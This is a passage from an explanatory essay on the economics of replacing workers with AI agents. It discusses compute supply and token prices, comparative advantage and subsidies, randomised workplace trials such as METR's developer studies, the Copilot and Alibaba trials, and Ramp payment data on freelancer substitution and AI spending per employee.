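Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe an estimate of how many agents the hardware could support, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, then multiplies that by the number of agents one chip can run at the same time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models,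 the most capable ones available.

If those agents ran day and night, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents.

These totals assume that every chip runs agents. AI companies also need chips for training and research, and data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That share would run 7 to 34 million frontier agents. Running around the clock, they could work as many hours as 28 to 144 million full-time workers. If offices used agents only 40 hours a week, the same chips would match only 7 to 34 million workers.

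Hours are also a poor measure of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million "digital employees" in March, but that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. They would be no faster than a person at tasks that involve clicking through desktop software, by the paper's estimate. Chips might therefore be plentiful for drafting reports but scarce for processing invoices in an old accounting program.

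### What happens to the price when everyone switches

In our example, reviewing the agent's work and redoing its failures costs $56 per task, so the company gains from using the agent as long as an attempt costs less than $64. The company currently pays $3 per attempt because providers can serve everyone who wants one at that price.

Suppose the available chips can run a million such attempts a day, and companies want three million at $3 each. Providers can raise the price until two million are no longer worth buying. If a million attempts are worth more than $64 each to other customers, the price will go above $64, and our company will keep its workers on the task. The company would have been right that the agent cost 2.5% as much as a worker when it made its plan, but wrong to assume that the price would stay that low once everyone else had the same plan.

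The cost threshold fails differently here. At $64, the company stops gaining from the agent even though inference costs only 53% as much as the worker.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens at current prices grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. If both rates held for a year, demand would roughly triple relative to supply. The demand figure is uncertain because it comes from indirect evidence, such as the number of tokens Google processes.

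Capacity also depends heavily on the type of work. Running one large open model, the Nvidia Blackwell chips in service at the end of 2025 could have generated about 20 billion tokens per second if the model processed 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 it generated. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common for agents, they could have generated only 500 million. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity of those chips for long agent tasks. The chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but software engineers are also a small fraction of office workers.

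If computing power runs short, Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and most users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Replacement of office workers would then probably continue on tasks that small models can do and stall on tasks that need the best models.

### Comparative advantage

If computing power stays scarce, people could keep some tasks even when AI is better at all of them. This follows from comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Under this principle, each task goes to the side that gives up less other work to do it.

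Suppose our worker can write four two-hour reports or fix one software bug in a day. An agent that runs all day can write five reports or fix ten bugs.

| | Reports per day | Bug fixes per day | Fixes given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Agent | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The agent is better at both tasks, but each report uses computing power that could have fixed two bugs. If a fix is worth $100 and plenty of bugs are waiting, the agent's owner can earn $1,000 a day from fixes and will sell reports only for at least $200 each. The worker costs $120 per report, so the company gives the reports to the worker.

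This $200 is the opportunity cost of the computing power, the value of its best alternative use. The electricity and chips for a day might cost only $15, or $3 per report. Competition pushes the price towards $3 when computing power is plentiful, but the price moves towards $200 when it is scarce. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell from a benchmark which price it will face.

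The argument implies that people would still have work, but not that it would pay $60 an hour. As chips become more plentiful, their owners run out of valuable bugs to fix and offer reports for less. Once an accepted report from an agent costs $50, an employer has little reason to pay a person $120 for one. The worker might still have a comparative advantage in writing reports, but at a much lower wage. Comparative advantage therefore protects current pay only while computing power is scarce enough.

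### How fast supply can grow

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Chips have also become better at running agents. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. His measure includes memory and communication between chips, which often limit agents.

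Algorithmic progress adds to this by reducing the computing needed for the same work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cuts the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If both rates continued and didn't overlap, the amount of fixed-quality work the world's chips could do would grow about 14-fold a year, faster than the tenfold growth in demand for tokens. A shortage of computing for work that last year's models could do therefore looks unlikely to last. Shortages could last longer for the best models, because customers keep moving to newer ones that use more computing.

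Companies are also limited in how fast they can add computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could still expand by taking capacity from other uses. After that, their growth depends on new chips and data centres. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

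In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) said that demand for chips still exceeded supply. But supply could exceed demand within a year or two. Li and Bye expect so much computing power that selling a fifth of it at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster than that, the world will have more agents than it can use, and prices will probably fall sharply.

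### Whether current prices are subsidised

Some people argue that AI is cheap only because investors cover part of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, commented that better technology only partly explains falling prices, because AI companies make large losses and so subsidise their users. If he is right, prices might rise when investors stop covering those losses, and a company that had replaced its staff would have to pay the higher prices.

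Whether a loss is a subsidy in this sense depends on what the provider spends its money on. For example, two providers could each sell a million attempts at $3 apiece and lose $3 million. The first spends $1 million on serving customers (the chips, electricity and staff needed to run the model) and $5 million on training and research. The second spends all $6 million on serving customers. If investors stopped covering the losses, the first could stop training and make a profit without raising its prices. The second would have to double its price or halve its costs to break even.

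The published totals don't show which of the two a real AI company resembles. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but doesn't separate the costs of serving customers from those of training. Even a company's overall profit on serving would be hard to interpret, because a flat monthly subscription could lose money on heavy users while business customers who pay by the token are profitable.

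A provider that stops training new models will soon have an outdated one, so in the long run its customers have to cover the cost of training. This is a reason to expect the best models to stay expensive. Training costs have less effect on the price of abilities that earlier models already had, because the developer has already spent the money and cheaper rivals have usually caught up.

Prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help show how much of the fall in AI prices comes from better technology rather than pricing decisions. A company that hosts someone else's model doesn't have to recover training costs, and competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving. Gundlach and colleagues found that among the models offering the best performance for the price, open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper per year on GPQA Diamond, a science test, compared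 with 5.3 times for all models. In competition maths, the figures were 4.7 and 11.7 times. Pricing decisions may therefore explain a good part of the price fall for maths, but most of the fall for science seems to come from better technology. This evidence isn't conclusive, because hosting companies can also sell at a loss to win customers.

Some of the price is also profit, which competition could reduce. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose relatively high margins, according to Epoch AI, make its chips worse value than some that other companies design for themselves.

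For the two-hour task, even a large subsidy would make little difference. If the true cost of an attempt were $6, an accepted result would cost $62 instead of $59. The current price of an attempt would have to rise more than twentyfold before the company went back to using the worker alone. Expensive agents leave much less room for price increases. At $40 an attempt, an accepted result would cost $96, and doubling the price of an attempt would raise that to $136, more than the worker's $120.

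## Experiments and surveys of workers who use AI

Benchmarks leave out much of the time people spend instructing an AI, correcting its work and waiting for colleagues. Researchers can measure some of this by giving AI to one group of workers but not another and comparing how they work. If they assign workers to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Most of these experiments study augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task, rather than substitution, where AI does the task instead.

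### Early experiments

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. It cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant, and less experienced workers gained most.

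Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants and found that AI improved their work on tasks that suited it. On a task that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Newer models haven't removed this problem. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 128 office workers at a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at acquiring, packaging and creating knowledge. Quality rose for packaging and creation but fell for acquisition, a drop that measuring only time would have missed.

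### METR's developer trials

METR's first trial, in early 2025, had a much less favourable result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers listed tasks they needed to do on open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and modify. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

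For the worker in our example, a 19% slowdown would add 23 minutes and $23 to the two-hour task, far more than the $3 cost of inference, but a company that relied on its developers' own estimates would have recorded a saving.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result is clearly different from zero, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

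METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR offered $50 an hour for work on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

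Leaving out a few tasks can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first five, the measured saving is 4%. Across all six, AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 50, a saving of 29%.

Developers held back tasks in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may be partly due to which tasks developers submitted. The problem was probably worse in the second trial, mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Some developers also struggled to report their hours because they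 did other work while an agent was running.

METR is considering trials that are shorter, pay more, or use tasks it chooses. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from leaving individual tasks out of the trial, but it would make recruiting people to work without AI even harder. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't give a company a figure to use in a cost calculation.

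### Email and meetings in the Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of ordinary office work, which followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. Randomly selected workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email in Outlook, meetings in Teams and documents in Word. Microsoft sells Copilot and ran the trial with the firms, but the results come from activity records, not from what workers remember or believe.

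Access to Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. This average includes people who had access but rarely used it. To estimate the effect on regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers in effect calculated

effect on regular users = effect of access ÷ increase in the share of regular users

Access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, so the estimated saving for these users was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time they had spent on email. This estimate assumes that occasional users saved nothing, and is too high if they saved some time. A later version of the paper reports that the 80% of workers with access who used the tool saved two hours a week in the second half of the trial.

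| Activity | Hours per week before | Change with access | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Work in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The changes for meetings and Word are too small to distinguish from zero.

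Regular users spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and about as promptly. Dillon and colleagues think email changed because people can reorganise their own inboxes without asking anyone, whereas shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Workers with access were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could also decide alone.

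Meetings might also have stayed the same length because AI made them more useful. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that workers used Copilot most often to summarise meetings. If nobody has to take notes, people may move other work, such as brainstorming, into the meeting. But that would probably also have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, and Dillon and colleagues found little sign of this.

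The results for documents fit the distinction between solitary and shared work less neatly. Regular users finished co-authored documents about three days sooner, compared with an average of 12 days before the trial, but were no faster with documents they wrote alone. AI may have helped them keep up with their colleagues' edits. They didn't take the lead on more documents, which would have required a change in responsibilities.

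If coordination is the obstacle, workers should change more when their colleagues also have Copilot. Dillon et al. tested this by comparing workers with more and fewer close colleagues who had access, and found no significant difference. The test was weak because even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The trial also took place when few companies had any plan for reorganising work around AI.

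More recent records also show a shift towards individual work. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) studied Microsoft 365 users at several large international companies. Among those who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions such as writing in Word rose by 21.2%, while communication actions rose by only 7.1%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so people may have used AI more because they had more to write. A count of actions is also weak evidence of whether the extra writing was useful.

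### An AI agent in customer service

Copilot helps workers with their own tasks, whereas an agent can do a task while a worker supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of this arrangement at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent that chatted with customers. The trial lasted 17 days.

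The agent was suitable only for standard requests, which made up 5.8% of chats. These chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same issue. Workers still handled all other chats themselves. Those became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2% and ratings didn't change significantly.

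Wang and colleagues then took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and compared them with similar chats that people had handled from the beginning. The results of these comparisons are less certain than the main results because they rely on matching chats.

| What happened | Share of chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
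| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant |
| Software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

A worker had to take over almost two-thirds of the chats, and those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. In the earlier formula for the cost per accepted result, redoing a failed task costs the same as doing it from scratch. That would underestimate the cost here, particularly once a customer was annoyed. Workers who took over chats with annoyed customers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

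Shorter chats didn't automatically save Alibaba money. Workers typically handled about three chats at once, so a chat's length doesn't measure the time a worker spent on it. Alibaba also paid these gig workers per chat, and for standard requests it paid them whether they or the agent resolved the chat. To reduce its wage bill, Alibaba would have had to pay less per chat or stop assigning workers to some chats.

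Even so, Alibaba began giving the agent to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended, less than four months after developing it. A company can adopt an agent quickly if it keeps its staff as supervisors and limits the agent to a small share of the work. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one might need less help.

### Startups that reorganise around AI

Companies may gain more from AI if they redesign their work around it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this with 515 fast-growing startups. All received technical training, access to frontier AI models and credits to pay for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their workflows, teams and business models around AI, while the rest attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

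The startups that studied these examples found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour was unchanged.

Both groups had the same models on the same terms, so the cost of AI relative to a worker would have been about the same for any given task. If relative cost alone decided which tasks went to AI, both groups should have given it the same ones. But some firms found more uses because they had seen what other companies did. Firms can therefore miss profitable uses of AI because they haven't thought of them, and a lower price wouldn't solve that.

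The revenue figure probably overstates what a typical startup gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. A few customers can also raise a young firm's revenue by a large percentage. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the ten-week programme, without hiring technical staff. An established company would have to change existing jobs, which could take much longer.

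The finding on labour is also hard to interpret. These startups grew faster without wanting more or fewer staff. If such growth would once have required extra employees, AI did some of their work, even though nobody lost a job.

### Time savings in science

Scientists report saving more time than the workers in the Copilot trial, but much of their work still can't go faster. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists would be lower.

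Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking that output. About 44% of the scientists said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

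A laboratory that can test only five hypotheses a month is limited in the same way as the insurer whose managers can approve only 40 claims a day. It gains little from a longer list of hypotheses. AI would improve the laboratory's results only if it helped the scientists choose better hypotheses or test them faster.

The seven-hour figure is the scientists' own estimate, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The evidence that scientists often check or correct AI's work is better. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise.

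### From saved hours to saved money

If our $90,000 worker saved 1.3 hours a week on email, as in the Copilot trial, that would come to 65 hours a year, worth $3,900 at $60 an hour. If the software cost $360 a year, the time saved would be worth almost eleven times as much, but the employer would still be spending $117,000 on the worker.

Almost a quarter of the time saved in the trial came from email outside working hours. That benefits the worker, but a company that pays a fixed salary wasn't paying for that time. The other 50 hours or so benefit the company only if the worker uses them well. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of work, although its quality could have improved without showing in the records.

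Some employers try to use the saved time by asking for more work. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Extra work doesn't always increase output. Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) that a code review bottleneck at software firms kept some of the gains from AI agents from reaching output or employment.

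In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A company can combine savings this large into a whole job more easily than small savings spread across many workers, provided the people who save the time do similar work. These figures are workers' own estimates, and the sample wasn't random.

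Saved time can overstate the gain when AI leads people to take on different work. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents separately about increases in their speed and in the value of what they produce. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a tool in two hours that would have taken 20 by hand. The developer seems to have saved 18 hours, worth $1,080 at our worker's rate. But if the tool is worth only $300, nobody would have built it by hand, and the company gains $300 minus $120 for the developer's two hours, or $180 before the cost of AI.

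### Why assistance is different from replacement

Trials of AI assistance compare people who have AI with people who don't. To decide whether to replace someone, a company needs to compare that person with AI working either alone or with a reviewer. The two comparisons can have opposite results. An agent might slow down an expert who watches every step, yet do the task well enough for $3 if the expert left it alone. AI might make a lawyer much faster without being able to finish a contract by itself.

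An experiment at Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, comes closer to testing whether AI can replace workers. Employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, so AI made up for the missing colleague. But the exercise covered only one part of these employees' jobs, and the company would still have needed someone to do the rest.

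AI that only assists workers can still reduce how many a company needs. If it cuts the time per task by 20%, the company in our example could do the same work with 32 people instead of 40, or keep all 40 and do 25% more. The choice depends largely on how much more work its customers want. A trial that compares individual workers for a few months can't measure this.

Such a trial would also miss reductions in hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. The companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical. But if companies commonly cut hiring rather than lay people off, many of the workers AI replaces won't appear in workplace trials because they were never hired.

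## Company spending data and reports of AI bills above pay

Payment records can show that a company has stopped buying human work, whereas trials don't measure how many people a company never hired. The records cover thousands of companies and don't depend on anyone's memory. They show what a company bought and when, but not how good the results were or how much staff time they took. Executives sometimes supply those details in anecdotes, but each anecdote covers one company, and the executives choose what to disclose.

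Much of the payment evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and software for paying bills and managing expenses. Ramp also sells tools for tracking and controlling AI spending, so it stands to gain when companies worry about their AI bills.

### Freelancers and AI in payment records

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 to test whether companies were replacing freelancers with AI. Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, studied companies that had paid online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both the first and second quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending.

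Between late 2021 and late 2025, the marketplaces' share of total company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the same quarter of 2025. These totals alone don't show that AI replaced freelancers. Companies could have cut back on freelancers to save money and bought AI for their own engineers.

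To better judge whether AI was replacing freelancers, Stevens used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. He sorted companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. Companies that relied heavily on freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI. If AI was replacing freelancers, these companies should have cut freelance spending more, and raised AI spending more, than companies that used few freelancers.

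They did both. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group had cut freelancers' share of its spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens then calculated

AI spending per freelance dollar = extra rise in AI spending ÷ extra fall in freelance spending

For the most exposed group, he estimated that each $1 fall in spending on freelancers went with about $0.03 more on AI.

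The most exposed companies also increased their AI spending earlier, while the next group's shift away from freelancers became statistically clear only in the final quarter. Smaller effects are harder to detect, so the true gap in timing may be narrower. AI providers didn't offer lower prices to companies with many freelancers, so price alone doesn't explain why those companies moved first. Stevens suggests that exploring AI tools has a fixed cost, which heavy users of freelancers can spread over more work.

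### Why freelance work fits the threshold

The cost threshold compares prices for a single task, which is roughly how companies buy freelance work. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* notes that freelance jobs are usually well-defined tasks, such as designing a logo or fixing some code, that need little knowledge of the company. A company that no longer needs a freelancer can let the contract expire without paying severance.

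If our company bought the two-hour task from a freelancer for $120, it could also save money immediately. It could give the task to an agent next week and save $120 minus the cost of the agent and the review. If salaried workers did the task, the company would have to combine the hours freed from about twenty of them before it could save one salary.

Freelance work is therefore useful for spotting early replacement, but it doesn't reliably show how fast replacement will happen elsewhere. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that online marketplaces cover only a small part of the labour market and mostly involve short individual contracts, so they reveal little about teams or whole firms.

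Even in freelance work, AI doesn't always reduce how much labour a company buys. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of Upwork data, found that AI-related jobs involved substantially more hours per contract than other jobs, at similar posted hourly rates. Companies may be buying fewer small tasks and more long projects, some of which involve setting up AI. The analysis compares different kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show what would have happened to the same jobs without AI.

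### From three cents to "25 times cheaper"

Stevens concludes that the most exposed companies made a "20 to 25x" cost saving. His own estimates imply a much wider range.

| Estimate | Extra AI spending per $1 less on freelancers | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group, reported ratio | $0.03 | 33× |
| Most exposed group, 0.8 points ÷ 15 points | $0.05 | 19× |
| Second most exposed group, reported ratio | $0.30 | 3.3× |

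Stevens thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the two groups, which would put the saving anywhere from about three to 33 times.

All these figures leave out some of the cost of using AI. Stevens couldn't see what companies spent on running their own systems or on engineers to build and maintain them, and he left out AI products from Google and Microsoft. The records also don't show how long employees spent instructing the AI and checking its work. Suppose a company stops paying a freelancer $1,000 and spends $30 on AI instead. If instructing and checking the AI takes a $60-an-hour employee four hours longer than managing the freelancer did, the new cost is $270. The freelancer then cost 3.7 times as much as the replacement, rather than 33 times.

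The fall in freelance spending may also have other causes. The most exposed companies' freelance spending was already significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022. Stevens chose this group for its high spending in one spring quarter, so it would include a company that hired freelancers then for a one-off project. That company's spending would have fallen afterwards even without ChatGPT. If AI caused only 5 of the 15 points of the fall, companies would have spent an extra 16 cents on AI per dollar of freelance spending it replaced, a saving of about sixfold.

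The method also excludes any increase in AI spending that all the groups shared. If AI's share of spending rose by 2 percentage points in the least exposed group and by 2.8 in the most exposed, only the 0.8-point difference counts. Some of the shared 2-point increase may have paid for work that freelancers used to do.

A company can also cut its freelance budget by dropping the work, for example by closing a blog that had few readers. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that some companies replaced freelancers with AI, and that the AI cost much less. The $0.03 isn't a cost ratio for a task, although it happens to be close to the 3% that the reanalysis of METR's data found for software.

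### Headcount at companies that pay for AI

A company that drops its freelancers may still hire employees. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's payment records to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 US firms. They compared firms that had started paying for AI with similar firms that started later. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in their first three months had, on average, 10.2% more staff over the next two years than if they had grown like the later adopters. The other adopters showed no clear change.

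This is evidence against buying a lot of AI quickly leading a company to shrink, but only weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that expect to grow may buy more AI. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed from the later adopters' by more than chance would explain.

Even the "heavy" spenders spent fairly little on AI, an average of $33.67 per employee a month, or about $400 a year, and they had only 27 employees on average. A company spending at that level is probably helping its staff use AI rather than replacing them, so the study can't show what happens to jobs when AI does most of the work.

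### The Ramp AI Index

In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* added AI spending per employee to the company's monthly AI Index. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month, about the price of a basic business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude, while the top 1% of firms spent $7,449. Later figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Ramp and Kharazian, 2026) show that spending has risen since then.

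| AI spending per employee per month | Median firm | Top 10% of firms | Top 1% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June edition | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

Our $90,000 worker costs $9,750 a month including benefits, and the top 1% of firms now spend more than that on AI per employee. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) puts a software engineer's pay at roughly $16,000 a month. The top firms' AI spending per employee rose from 47% of that pay in June to 64% in October. The median firm's AI spending per employee is less than 0.2% of what our worker costs.

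The top 1% are about 500 companies. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describes them as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, and estimates that they provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. The index also counts payments for tokens that a company uses in its own products. A ten-person startup that sells an AI service to a million people could have a very large AI bill per employee without using AI for any of its employees' work.

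The rest of the sample isn't typical of American business either. It consists of more than 85,000 Ramp customers, and the spending figures cover only those that pay for AI. TechInformed notes that 56% of firms in Ramp's data paid for AI in July, while a US Census Bureau survey found that 22% of businesses used it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ramp counts purchases and the Census Bureau asks about use, but Ramp's customers probably adopt AI earlier than most businesses. However, Ramp's data exclude free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work.

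Ramp also revises its figures for the top 1% a lot after first publishing them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that their spending had fallen 9.7%, from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Fortune (2026) cited the fall as part of a "crack in the AI thesis". Ramp has since raised the August figure to $8,568, above the July figure it originally reported.

### Who is using the AI

The timing of AI use can suggest whether AI works alone or helps employees, which total spending doesn't show. Agents that worked around the clock would use about a seventh (14%) of each week's tokens on Sundays. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise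 most AI use.

He is probably right about coding, where a developer usually sets an agent to work. The argument is weaker for tasks that arrive during office hours. An agent that processed invoices unsupervised would also be busiest on weekdays, because suppliers send most invoices then.

Kharazian's breakdown by department suggests that AI might replace customer support workers next. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Much of the support spending may be for chatbots, which can answer customers without an employee. Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper models, so AI could take over a lot of their work without adding much to total spending.

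### AI bills at Nvidia and Uber

Rogelberg cited Bryan Catanzaro's remark about his Nvidia team's computing costs as evidence that AI was more expensive than human workers. But Catanzaro works on applied deep learning, and his remark doesn't separate the cost of chips for his team's experiments from the cost of any AI that helps with office tasks. Hiring more people couldn't replace the computing used in those experiments. Catanzaro, whose employer sells the chips, also gave no figures.

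Uber's case is closer to ordinary business use. The company had encouraged employees to use AI, even ranking them on leaderboards. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* ("tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible). Ramp also reports that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to link rising spending on Claude to more value for customers.

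Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Chinese columnist 江瀚视野 in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (2026). Employees can ask for more.

Uber hasn't disclosed the size of the budget, so running out shows only that spending was higher than planned. The cap suggests that, for most employees, AI still cost much less than their pay. An engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $3,000 a month, or about 19% of a $16,000 monthly salary.

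Uber responded to its high AI bill by finding cheaper ways to use AI. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reported in late August that the company had reduced its costs while using more AI. The idea of a cost threshold might instead lead people to expect a company with an excessive AI bill to go back to human labour.

### Bills per employee and costs per task

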